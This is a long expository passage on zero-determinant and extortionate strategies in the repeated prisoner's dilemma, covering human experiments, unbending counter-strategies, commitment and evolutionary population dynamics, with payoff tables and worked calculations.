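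Extortion was therefore profitable in this setting, though 2.71 is still below the 3 that both sides would have earned from steady cooperation. The partners had two incentives to cooperate. Extortioners reciprocated cooperation 43 percent of the time, which gave some reward for cooperating within each ten-round block, and uncooperative partners risked being replaced. A zero-determinant player, by contrast, has to create the whole incentive through her moves. Single players who resisted an extortioner were usually replaced, and many of those replaced said afterwards that they regretted their early choices. Even so, slightly more than half of the double players with this power did not use it to extort.

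### What choices reveal about a strategy

In the 2014 and 2016 computer experiments, the researchers wrote the programs' rules, so those opponents were certainly zero-determinant players. When people play each other, researchers have to infer each player's rule from their choices alone, which are much weaker evidence that someone is using a zero-determinant strategy.

If a player's 49 rounds divide evenly among the four possible previous outcomes, each of her four estimated probabilities rests on about 12 observations and has a standard error of up to 0.14. The earlier test for a zero-determinant rule combines all four estimates, and its result would have a standard error of about 0.6, making it hard to distinguish such a rule from many others. The test also assumes that she followed one rule throughout.

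Becks and Milinski used an indirect test, checking whether both players' payoffs rose with the partner's cooperation and whether the extortion-like player's rose faster. The second condition is met nearly automatically, because a partner's cooperation adds 3 or 4 points to the other player's payoff in that round. The first condition is more informative. Cooperating lowers the partner's own payoff by 1 or 2 points in that round, so his payoff can rise with his cooperation only if the other player reciprocates. A player who always defects would therefore fail the test, but almost any partial reciprocator would pass.

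Becks and Milinski had also selected as extortion-like only players who earned at least 10 percent more than their partners, and whose partners' payoff did not fall in the block where the partners cooperated most. They therefore tested for a pattern in pairs they had chosen partly for showing it. They say that the behavior is not strictly extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, and that the extortion-like player earned less than the partner in some cases with little cooperation.

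Researchers who try to infer ordinary strategies from choices face similar trouble. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, note that earlier attempts used short games and different assumptions about which strategies were possible, and reached very different conclusions. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided the problem by having people specify their strategies, including any randomization. Most people randomized at first, but with experience they moved toward tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect, which do not involve randomization.

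If a player's opponents use those three strategies, her long-run payoffs are as follows.

| Her strategy | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Extortion does no better against any of them than always defecting does, and tit-for-tat does at least as well as every other strategy in the table. People who specify a strategy in advance may behave differently when they meet an extortioner and can change their minds, as the students in the long, disclosed games did.

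## Opponents who resist on purpose

Students in the 2014 experiment who withheld cooperation from an extortionate program could not have changed its behavior, because its rule was fixed, but they did not know that. Against a person, withholding cooperation can be worth the immediate loss, since someone who loses money by extorting may stop. Press and Dyson excluded opponents who reason this way from their main result.

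### The belief that she might change

Press and Dyson say an opponent has a theory of mind if he believes that the extortioner has a strategy of her own and could change it in response to what he does. An adapting opponent lacks this belief. Psychologists use the term more broadly. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) define it as understanding people's behavior through mental states such as desires and beliefs. They built a simulated agent that cooperates with others it infers are like itself.

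An opponent who knows an extortioner's strategy has a reason to resist only if he thinks she might change it. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, define theory of mind as knowing how an opponent behaves and adjusting to it. Steady cooperation is the best reply to the extortioner's current strategy, so a player with only this ability would give in to her. He would not always extort others, either. Glynatsi and Knight computed the best memory-one strategy against 1,000 random pairs of opponents, and many of the results were far from extortionate.

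### Extortion as an ultimatum

UEN Pressbooks' *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* gives the standard prediction for selfish players in an ultimatum game. The proposer offers a cent and keeps the rest, and the responder accepts, because refusing would leave both with nothing.

An extortion factor works like an offer in the ultimatum game. If the opponent always cooperates, the two players share their gains above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 in the ratio χ to 1, so a factor of 3 offers him a quarter of those gains and a factor of 1.5 offers him 40 percent. He can refuse by always defecting, which leaves both with 1. Press writes in an essay for Inference (2021) that a 60:40 split is quite typical in ultimatum experiments and that responders rarely accept less than $20 or $30 out of $100. A factor of 1.5 is an ordinary offer by that standard, yet the students who faced it in 2014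 cooperated in only about 40 percent of rounds. One likely reason is that they had to infer the offer from many rounds of play, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game sees it.

Refusing can also increase a player's total score in the repeated game, which it never does for a selfish responder in a single ultimatum game. Suppose she uses a factor of 3 and he defects for 50 rounds, with 500 rounds left afterward. He loses 0.91 points a round by refusing, or about 45 in all. If she then gives way and accepts an equal split, he earns 3 a round instead of 1.91 and gains about 545 points. He should refuse if he thinks the chance of her giving way is more than one in twelve. If only 50 rounds were left, the chance would have to be more than five in six.

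The extortioner can make the same calculation. While her opponent refuses, she earns 1 point a round, but she could earn 3 by offering an equal split. She therefore loses 100 points by holding out for 50 rounds. If he then gives in, she gains 0.73 a round over the equal split, or 364 points in the remaining 500 rounds. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that he will give in is more than 27 percent. She loses more from a standoff than he does, so an extortioner who can reconsider is in the weaker position.

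A selfish opponent could refuse on these grounds even if he didn't mind unfairness. Someone who refuses on principle, as some of the students seemed to, would refuse even if the extortioner could never change her strategy.

### Why she goes to lunch

An extortioner can escape the standoff by committing to her rule and leaving, since her opponent then gains nothing by refusing. Dyson used to joke that he and Press had solved the prisoner's dilemma, and that "the winning strategy is to go to lunch".

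Press and Dyson give an extortionate player different advice for two kinds of opponent. If her opponent merely adapts, she should fix her strategy and leave. If he has a theory of mind, she should stay and watch for signs that he is refusing, such as payoffs that never rise, and then perhaps lower her extortion factor, even to 1. The second piece of advice undermines her threat, because her willingness to watch and give way makes refusal worthwhile for him. She would do better to leave in this case too, provided he knows she has left.

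If the opponent does not know that the extortioner has gone, he defects and waits for a concession that nobody is there to make, and both earn 1 until he gives up. Press describes this mistake in his essay. An opponent notices that the extortioner gains five times as much as he does and decides to hold both of them at the mutual-defection payoff until she offers a deal. He hurts only himself, because she has gone.

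Her own evidence is also ambiguous. If her payoffs never rise, he could be refusing on purpose or defecting out of habit, or he may not have learned yet that cooperation would raise his payoff. Giving way brings her 3 a round from an opponent who is refusing, but nothing extra from one who defects out of habit. A slow learner might need a lower extortion factor, a sharper rule or more time.

### Reversing the roles

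He can also be the one who fixes a strategy and leaves. If it is one of the strategies that Chen and Fu call unbending, she loses by demanding more. The simplest case is the generous opponent with a factor of 3, against whom a learning extortioner gave up extortion. Her payoff against him comes from the crossing of two lines. He enforces

his − 3 = 3(hers − 3).

She extorts with factor χ. Write G for his gain above 1, so that he earns 1 + G and she earns 1 + χG. Putting these into his relation gives G − 2 = 3(χG − 2), and therefore G = 4/(3χ − 1). Her payoff is

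1 + 4χ/(3χ − 1) = (7χ − 1)/(3χ − 1),

which falls as χ rises. The table compares this opponent with one who gives in and always cooperates. Her payoff comes first.

| Her factor χ | He is generous with factor 3 | He gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 2.6, 1.8 | 3.5, 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.5, 1.5 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| 10 | 2.38, 1.14 | 4.13, 1.31 |

Against the generous opponent, raising χ still increases the extortioner's share of the gains, but the gains shrink faster than her share grows. In Dartmouth's *What Math Can Teach Us About Standing Up to Bullies* (2023), Hilbe said he liked the idea of behaviors that encourage an extortioner "to eventually settle at a fairer outcome".

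Until she settles, resisting lowers his payoff. At χ = 3 he earns 1.5 a round instead of the 1.91 he would earn by giving in, and if she never changes, he loses that 0.41 in every round. Always defecting would lose him more than twice as much. His resistance lowers her payoff by 1.23 a round.

Her incentive to be fairer is also weaker when χ is high. Lowering χ from 3 to 2 earns her only 0.1 more a round, and lowering it from 10 to 9 earns her about 0.005 more. An extortioner with a high χ who experiments with small changes might not notice that lowering it raises her payoff.

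He can strengthen her incentive to moderate by using a smaller generosity factor, but he then earns less while she keeps extorting. With a factor of 1.5, an extortioner with χ = 3 earns 1.86 and he earns 1.29, so she would gain 1.14 by moving to an equal split. With a factor of 10, she earns 2.86 and he earns 1.62, so she would gain only 0.14. In the limit of a very large factor, he becomes an equalizer who gives her 3 whatever she demands, so she has no reason to moderate.

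### The four classes

A strategy is unbending if, against every extortioner with χ above 1, the extortioner's payoff falls as χ rises and does not depend on φ, the quantity in her rule that sets how sharply she reacts. Chen and Fu added the second condition because she could otherwise recover some of her loss by adjusting φ.

Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, found every memory-one strategy that satisfies the condition on φ and sorted them into six groups. Two of the groups don't help him resist. In one, he always cooperates after a round in which he cooperated, so she earns more by demanding more. In the other, he never cooperates after mutual defection, and she earns 1 whatever she demands. The other four groups contain the unbending strategies. In the table, q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄ are his chances of cooperating after both cooperated, after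 only he cooperated, after only he defected and after both defected.

| Class | Form | Condition at payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | q₁ = 1, q₃ = 0 | q₂ between 3/19 and 1; q₄ above 0 and at most 2(1 − q₂)(19q₂ − 3)/(3q₂² − q₂ + 30) |
| B | q₂ = q₃ = 0 | None qualifies; the class exists only if T + S is below 2P |
| C | q₁ = q₂ = q₃ | q₁ between 1/3 and 1; q₄ above 0 and below (3q₁ − 1)(1 − q₁)/(5 − 3q₁) |
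| D | Zero-determinant | Baseline above 1 and a factor above 1 |

Class D covers every zero-determinant strategy with a factor above 1 except the extortionate ones. Its generous strategies are the best for resisting extortion, because an extortioner's payoff approaches the resister's baseline as she moderates her demand. Her payoff therefore approaches 3 when the baseline is 3, but only 2 when it is 2.

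The rule (1, 0.522, 0, 0.121) is an example from class A. It is called the PSO Gambler because a particle swarm optimization search produced it. An extortioner playing against it earns about 1.99 at χ = 2 and 1.91 at χ = 3, compared with 3 for an equal split, so it punishes a modest demand much harder than the generous strategy does. The player using the rule earns 1.30 at χ = 3. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studies the same rule in populations.

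Class C strategies do less well. The rule (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.05) is unbending, but even if the extortioner lowers χ almost to 1, both players get only about 1.52. For both to get close to 3, the unbending player has to cooperate nearly always after every outcome except mutual defection.

Tit-for-tat falls just outside the definition. Against it, an extortioner earns 1 at every χ above 1 and can earn 3 only by giving up extortion altogether. Chen and Fu treat tit-for-tat as a limiting case of class D.

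The definition compares extortioners only with one another, but she might prefer another kind of strategy, such as always defecting. At the usual payoffs, always defecting against a class A strategy earns less than the 3 available from cooperation. In a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, Chen and Fu proved that a player who reacts only to the opponent's last move always does best by cooperating with a class A opponent if b/c is at least the golden ratio, about 1.62. Below that ratio, some class A strategies are lenient enough that she earns more by always defecting.

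### Win-stay, lose-shift does not resist

In their abstract, Chen and Fu give win-stay, lose-shift as an example of an unbending strategy, but in the body of the paper they restrict this to games in which T + S is less than 2P. At the usual payoffs win-stay, lose-shift is not unbending, and a plot in their supplement shows the extortioner's payoff rising with her demand.

Against this opponent she earns 1 + 5χ/(3χ + 2) and he earns 1 + 5/(3χ + 2).

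| Her factor χ | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 1.16 |

Once either player has defected, the two never again cooperate in the same round, for the reason given earlier. For each round in which she cheats him, there is one round of mutual defection and an average of (χ + 4)/(4χ + 1) rounds in which he cheats her. The greedier she is, the less often he can cheat her, but he still cooperates after every mutual defection.

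An equal split, at exactly χ = 1, would still be better for her. She would then never defect after mutual cooperation, so if both players opened by cooperating they would earn 3 each. But she would not find this by lowering χ gradually, because her payoff falls toward 2 as χ approaches 1 and jumps only when χ reaches 1.

When T + S is below 2P, as in the game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, the extortioner earns less, not more, by demanding more.

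### Whoever changes more slowly

Press and Dyson's result and Chen and Fu's both favor the player who keeps a fixed strategy. Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at once and varied their relative speeds. The outcome approaches Chen and Fu's fixed-strategy result when the opponent adapts very slowly, and Press and Dyson's when the extortioner does. At intermediate relative speeds, Chen and Fu describe an arms race in which a player who responds quickly to immediate gains can end up with less influence over the long run.

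In their simulations, a resister who learned fast could still bring about fairness and cooperation as long as he stayed somewhat unbending. They are more cautious about real opponents, who may struggle to recognize extortion by a stranger and may give up too soon because doing so earns them more in the short run. They cite the experiments in which bonuses or the power to replace partners helped extortioners prevail.

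### Commitments that the other player can see

Fixing a strategy influences the other player only if he knows about it. D'Arcangelo and colleagues studied this in a simpler game, a trust game in which both players move at the same time. The truster does best by matching the trustee's move, but the trustee is always tempted to defect. She can extort him simply by cooperating at random with a fixed probability, whatever he does. With the payoffs they used, his best reply is to cooperate as long as she cooperates at least a quarter of the time, and she then earns more than she would from full mutual cooperation.

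Suppose she intends to cooperate half the time and he can react only to the outcome of the previous round. Her plan includes frequent defections, so to cooperate throughout he has to cooperate even after she defects. She then loses nothing by defecting every time. He cannot punish her for cooperating less than half the time, because a single defection doesn't show whether she is keeping to her plan.

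D'Arcangelo and colleagues prove that when he can see only the last outcome, no equilibrium that realizes the full gains from cooperation gives her more than the mutual-cooperation payoff, however complicated her strategy. If she also cooperates at a fixed rate, no equilibrium gives her more than that. When he can see the probability with which she cooperated, he can refuse to cooperate unless it was high enough, and extortionate equilibria exist for every probability from one quarter upward if she cares enough about later rounds.

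The first result depends on his short memory. With a longer record, he could estimate her rate of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fixed schedule of defections avoids the problem, because he sees any departure from it immediately.

They tested the predictions with 112 students in Trento. Each student kept one role and met a new partner in each of at least 20 rounds. In one treatment trusters saw only what the trustee had done in the previous round, and in the other they saw how often she had cooperated so far. Afterwards the students submitted strategies that a computer played for them.

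| | Truster sees her last move | Truster sees her rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees who beat the mutual-cooperation payoff, playing directly | 0 of 27 | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| The same, with submitted strategies | 0 of 27 | 17 of 29 (59%) |

Trustees tried to extort in both treatments. When they submitted strategies, 48 percent of those whose partners saw only the last move chose an extortionate probability of cooperating, and none of them profited. When partners could see the rate of cooperation, the most common submitted choice was 75 percent. In that treatment, no truster whose behavior the researchers could classify insisted on full cooperation, and roughly 20 percent were willing to cooperate with a trustee who cooperated only a quarter of the time. D'Arcangelo and colleagues note that rarely more than 10 percent of people accept the worst offers in ultimatum experiments, and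 conclude that fairness mattered less in their game.

The design probably encouraged that tolerance. A truster who refused an extortionate trustee might have made her more cooperative, but he would meet someone else in the next round, so only her later partners would benefit. He had no selfish reason to refuse, unlike someone who plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against the same extortioner. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people resist extortion, though it is good evidence that extortion needs a visible commitment.

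In the prisoner's dilemma her commitment is harder to see. It consists of four probabilities and a promise never to change them, and no record of past play can prove that she will keep it. She could hand the game to a program and show him the code. In the long games that Wang and colleagues ran, telling students that they faced a fixed program had some of this effect.

### Choosing what to commit to

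Once both players can commit, they face a new game in which each chooses a commitment in view of what the other may choose. We have to ask again which choices form an equilibrium. Suppose each can commit to extortion with a factor of 3, generosity with a factor of 3, or always cooperating. Her payoff is listed first.

| | He extorts | He is generous | He always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| She extorts | 1, 1 | 2.5, 1.5 | 3.73, 1.91 |
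| She is generous | 1.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| She always cooperates | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If they choose at the same time and neither randomizes, there are three equilibria: she extorts and he gives in, he extorts and she gives in, or both are generous. The table gives no basis for choosing among them, just as there was none for choosing among the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

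The order of moves determines the outcome, because the player who visibly commits first extorts and the other gives in. A selfish player who is sure of committing first therefore has no use for an unbending strategy, but a player who values an equal outcome for its own sake does.

A selfish player may do best by being generous when he is unsure whether his opponent has already committed to a strategy. Suppose she has either already committed to extorting him with a factor of 3 or will see his commitment and play her best reply. Extortion earns him 1 in the first case and 3.73 in the second, while generosity earns him 1.5 or 3. Always cooperating earns him 1.91 or 0, since her best reply is to defect every time. He should extort if he thinks the chance that she has already committed is below 59 percent, be generous if it is between 59 and 88 percent, and always cooperate if it is higher.

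## Populations that imitate success

Evolutionary game theory studies players who lack the foresight to choose a commitment. Each member of a population plays the repeated game with many others and occasionally copies someone who seems to be doing better. A player's success is her average payoff over all her opponents. At the usual payoffs, an extortioner never earns less than the person she is playing, but she can have a lower average than players who lose to her, because they also earn something from one another.

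### Extortioners among cooperators

Suppose a population contains only extortioners with a factor of 3 and players who always cooperate. The table shows what the row player earns.

| | Against an extortioner | Against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.73 |
| Cooperator | 1.91 | 3 |

When players copy whoever earns more, extortioners and cooperators can each invade a population of the other. A lone extortioner among cooperators earns 3.73 while they earn about 3. A lone cooperator among extortioners earns 1.91 while they earn about 1, even though he scores less than his opponent in every match.

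If a share x of the population extorts, extortioners average x + 3.73(1 − x) and cooperators average 1.91x + 3(1 − x). These averages are equal at x = 4/9. Above that share cooperators earn more and become more common, and below it extortioners do. At x = 4/9 everyone averages 2.52, less than the 3 that cooperators averaged before extortion appeared.

For a general extortion factor χ, the equilibrium share of extortioners is 2(χ − 1)/(2χ + 3). With χ = 10, extortioners make up 78 percent of the population and everyone averages only 1.68 points per round.

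### Newcomers at the balance

The balance breaks down when a player who always defects arrives. He gets 1 from each extortioner and 5 from each cooperator, for an average of 3.22, so others copy him. Defectors earn more than extortioners against cooperators and the same against everyone else, so the ratio of defectors to extortioners rises while any cooperators remain. Cooperators get nothing from defectors and eventually disappear. Then everyone earns 1, and copying favors neither remaining type. A few cooperators could return only if extortioners made up more than 11/21 of the population, and their return would again help defectors most.

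Tit-for-tat players do not gain at the 4/9 balance, where they get 1 from extortioners and 3 from cooperators, an average of 2.11. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, write that tit-for-tat can always invade such a mixture, but their payoff table implies the opposite, since a tit-for-tat player there never earns more than an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat does better once the cooperators have gone, because its players earn 1 against defectors and extortioners, like everyone else, and more against each other.

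Win-stay, lose-shift can invade the population at equilibrium only if players sometimes make mistakes. Without mistakes, its users average 2.31. With them, its users average 2.87, because after a mistake a win-stay, lose-shift player keeps defecting against an unconditional cooperator until the next mistake, which raises the player's average against cooperators from 3 to 4.

### Copying with errors

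Hilbe and colleagues model imitation as a random process. At each step one player compares her average payoff with that of another player chosen at random, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(s·(her payoff − the other's payoff))).

The number s measures how strongly payoffs affect whether an imitator copies another player. With s = 1, she copies someone who earns a point more than she does 73 percent of the time, and someone who earns a point less 27 percent of the time. She also occasionally tries a random strategy. This is a cruder kind of bounded rationality than that of the adapting opponent, who tests changes against one fixed partner. An imitator does not know why the other player is doing well, or whether the same strategy would do well for her.

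Hilbe and colleagues' main example is a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, with players choosing among always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift, and extortion with a factor of 2. When only always defect and win-stay, lose-shift were available, most players defected at every population size, because win-stay, lose-shift earns a higher payoff only after half the population has adopted it. Adding extortioners changed this in large populations. Defectors and extortioners earn the same payoff against each other, so the number of extortioners can drift upward by chance. Once extortioners are common, a few win-stay, lose-shift players earn more than anyone else and take over. Hilbe and colleagues therefore call extortioners catalysts for cooperation, though extortioners were never the most common type and tit-for-tat promoted cooperation slightly better.

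The takeover depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always defects averages 3 against win-stay, lose-shift players, the same as they earn from one another, so they have no protection against defectors. In the five-strategy model, the share of win-stay, lose-shift players fell as the temptation payoff rose toward 5. But when Hilbe and colleagues allowed every memory-one strategy, large populations settled near a modified win-stay, lose-shift that cooperated only about two thirds of the time after mutual defection, which reduces what a defector can earn against it.

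### Why small populations favor extortion

Suppose everyone in a population of N extorts with factor χ, and one player switches to a strategy that earns 1 + G against an extortioner. He meets only extortioners, so he averages 1 + G. Each extortioner earns 1 + χG against him and 1 against each of her other N − 2 opponents, so she averages 1 + χG/(N − 1). He outscores the extortioners only if N − 1 is greater than χ.

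Extortioners with a factor of 3 can persist in a population of up to four. Press and Dyson showed the extortioner coming out ahead in the smallest case, a population of two. In a population of 100, she would need a factor above 99, which would leave a cooperating opponent a gain of only about 0.03. Hilbe and colleagues found the same threshold in their adaptive-dynamics study, which follows a population through many small changes of strategy.

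Simulations over all memory-one strategies gave the same result. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's runs, each with ten million new strategies, only small populations spent more time near extortion than chance would predict. The limit was about ten players in the game with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, and about twenty with the usual payoffs. In the first game, populations of more than twenty were close to win-stay, lose-shift more than 98 percent of the time. When players could also play against themselves, small populations behaved much like large ones. This is good evidence that small populations favor extortion because extortioners in them rarely play each other.

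### Equalizers, mutation and self-recognition

Equalizers have a similar weakness. The equalizer that sets every opponent's average payoff to 2 earns less from win-stay, lose-shift players than they earn from each other. When Adami and Hintze put the two strategies in one population, the equalizers therefore died out from every starting share between 10 and 90 percent. Simulations with 1,024 players, in which a pair played about 500 moves on average, gave the same result.

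An equalizer can outcompete some cooperative strategies. For example, the cooperative strategy (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42) earns 2.11 against itself, while the equalizer earns 2.125 against it. This advantage among a fixed set of strategies did not last when Adami and Hintze allowed mutation, and a population that started with only this equalizer evolved into the cooperative strategy. A small random change to a zero-determinant rule almost always produces a rule that fixes no payoff relation, and these mutants kept the equalizer from persisting.

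Both weaknesses come from how zero-determinant players treat each other, so Adami and Hintze considered players who carry a recognizable tag. Tagged equalizers cooperate with one another and hold everyone else to a payoff of 2. The payoffs in a contest with always defect are as follows.

| | Against a tagged equalizer | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged equalizer | 3 | 0.75 |
| Defector | 2 | 1 |

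The tagged players take over if they start with more than 20 percent of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognize each other and cooperate, they earn 3 a round from each other, and the tagged players need to start with more than 69 percent. Extorting outsiders would remove the 20 percent threshold, because an extortioner never earns less than 1 from a defector. But anyone who fakes the tag and defects earns 5 a round from tagged players.

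Players with longer memories could recognize each other by their moves, without a tag. Press and Dyson's result that a longer memory brings no advantage applies to a single pair of players. It does not cover what long-memory players earn from each other, which matters in a population as much as how they treat strangers.

### From extortion to generosity

A population of extortioners can become generous in small steps. Suppose everyone extorts with a factor of 3 and so earns 1. One player then keeps that factor but raises her baseline to 1.1. Against an extortioner, she earns 1.025 and her opponent earns 1.075. She loses the match, but in a large population the extortioners hardly ever meet her and average about 1, so others copy her. The same reasoning applies at every baseline below 3.

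Hilbe and colleagues analyzed this for all strategies that enforce a linear relation, including unconditional ones such as always defect. If the players' payoffs rise together, the baseline climbs to 3 and the population becomes generous. If one player's gain is the other's loss, the population moves toward always defect. It can leave that state by drifting through extortion, because a defector who switches to extortion earns no less among other defectors. When the researchers barred new strategies close to extortion, average payoffs fell at every population size above two, and populations of 100 almost never reached cooperation.

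Generous populations do not last either. Players who cooperate too readily also earn 3 among generous players, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. The population therefore cycles from defection to extortion, generosity, excessive cooperation, and back to defection. Large populations spend more of the cycle cooperating.

These small steps leave room for a great deal of generosity, since a generous strategy is stable against them whenever its factor is below N − 1. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set a harder test by allowing any newcomer at all, with any length of memory. They call a strategy robust if no newcomer has a better chance of taking over the population than it would have by luck alone, which is one in N. When payoffs influence copying only weakly, the robust zero-determinant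 strategies are exactly the generous ones with a factor of at most

(2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The limit is 1.73 in a population of ten and approaches 2 as the population grows. (Stewart and Plotkin write χ for the inverse of the factor used here.)

The limit on generosity comes from what happens while newcomers spread. In a large population with weak selection, their success depends on whether they earn more than residents when they make up a third of the population. Suppose newcomers cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, while residents play a generous strategy with a factor of 3. Newcomers earn 3 from each other and 2.23 from residents, an average of 2.49. Residents earn 0.69 from newcomers and 3 from each other, an average of 2.23, so the newcomers do better. If the residents use a factor of 1.5 instead, the newcomers average 2.05 and the residents 2.29.

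Stewart and Plotkin also proved that, in any population of more than two players, a generous strategy can replace any zero-determinant strategy whose baseline is below the mutual-cooperation payoff. Their 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players began with extortion and moved to generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, large populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Zero-determinant strategies as a whole, however, became rarer than chance would predict as populations grew.

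Results are less uniform for a short list of classic strategies. Defectors tended to win in very small populations. In larger ones, either win-stay, lose-shift or a generous strategy tended to win, depending on the mutation rate and the strategies included. All these simulations keep the payoffs fixed. The University of Pennsylvania's *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness* describes later work in which Stewart and Plotkin let the available payoffs vary, and selfish strategies could then do better even in a large population.

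### Two populations that change at different speeds

Becoming common no longer hurts extortioners if they play only members of another population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 40 host organisms, each playing the repeated game with its own 20 symbionts, again with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Everyone cooperated unconditionally at the start. When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same speed, both ended up always defecting.

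When symbionts evolved 200 times as fast as their hosts, they defected at first and gained from it. Over many generations the hosts began to extort them, and the symbionts responded by cooperating. The hosts ended with an average payoff above the 2 points that players get from mutual cooperation, and their gain was more than ten times that of the symbionts. Biologists call an advantage from slow evolution the Red King effect. Chen and Fu found a similar advantage in a single pair of players who adapt at different speeds.

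Hosts extort successfully only because they change slowly. If they changed quickly, they would switch from extortion to always defecting, as an extortioner who keeps learning does, and both sides would return to mutual defection. The two runs, which the researchers call typical, show that slow hosts can extort but not how much slower than the other side they must be.

### Playing only with neighbors

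Players on a grid who copy their neighbors tend to form clusters of the same type, which hurts extortioners and helps cooperators. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* placed 100 players on a square grid, each with four neighbors. When a player died, a neighbor's strategy filled the space, with a slight advantage for neighbors who earned more. The study used the usual payoffs and an unbending strategy called the PSO Gambler. The more an extortioner demands from a player using this strategy, the less she earns.

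| Extortion factor | Strategies in the population | Always cooperate | Extortion | PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two | 57% | 43% | – |
| 3 | Three | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| Very large | Two | 50% | 50% | – |
| Very large | Three | 33% | 28% | 39% |

These are long-run shares from the paper's formulas, which its simulations matched closely. Once unbending players are present, extortioners stay below one third however much they demand. The shares are all fairly close to equal because payoffs have very little effect in the model, and stronger selection could change them considerably. The model also leaves out always defect, the strategy that upset the 4/9 balance.

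How players change strategy matters on a grid too. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, found that imitation among neighbors reproduced the outcomes already known from earlier models. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) compared imitation with myopic updating, in which a player considers which strategy would earn her the most against her present neighbors. With imitation, neither extortion nor unconditional cooperation lasted, whatever the payoffs. With myopic updating, both coexisted with always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift if the temptation to defect was large enough or if some players had many more neighbors than others. An extortioner's neighbor gains by cooperating with her. A myopic player can act on this, but an imitator sees only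 that the extortioner earns more than he does.

### When survivors are also Nash equilibria

In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, a strategy can resist every newcomer only if it is a best reply to itself. Otherwise a few players with a better reply would earn more than everyone else, and others would copy them. Generous strategies meet this condition, but extortionate ones don't, whatever their extortion factor, because a player earns more by cooperating with an extortioner than by extorting her.

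A strategy can be in Nash equilibrium with itself and still be replaced in a population that imitates success. Two equalizers are always in equilibrium, but win-stay, lose-shift players can earn as much against an equalizer as another equalizer would, and earn more against each other. Strong generosity is also an equilibrium strategy, because a player who defects against it earns 2.23 instead of 3. It fails Stewart and Plotkin's test because defection also lowers the generous player's score, which affects who gets copied when players imitate relative success but is not part of the equilibrium condition.

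Extortioners can also survive without being in equilibrium. In a population of four who all extort with a factor of 5, one player could raise her payoff from 1 to 1.59 by always cooperating. The other three would then average 1.98, so nobody would copy her and she might well copy them. The slow hosts are not in equilibrium with their symbionts either, since any host would gain at once by always defecting.

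Hilbe and colleagues report that no Nash equilibrium among their five strategies includes extortioners, but their payoff table allows one kind that does. In a population of defectors with a small share of extortioners, everyone earns the mutual-defection payoff, and none of the five strategies would earn more. A few tit-for-tat players can destabilize this population because they earn as much as the others against defectors and extortioners, and more against each other.
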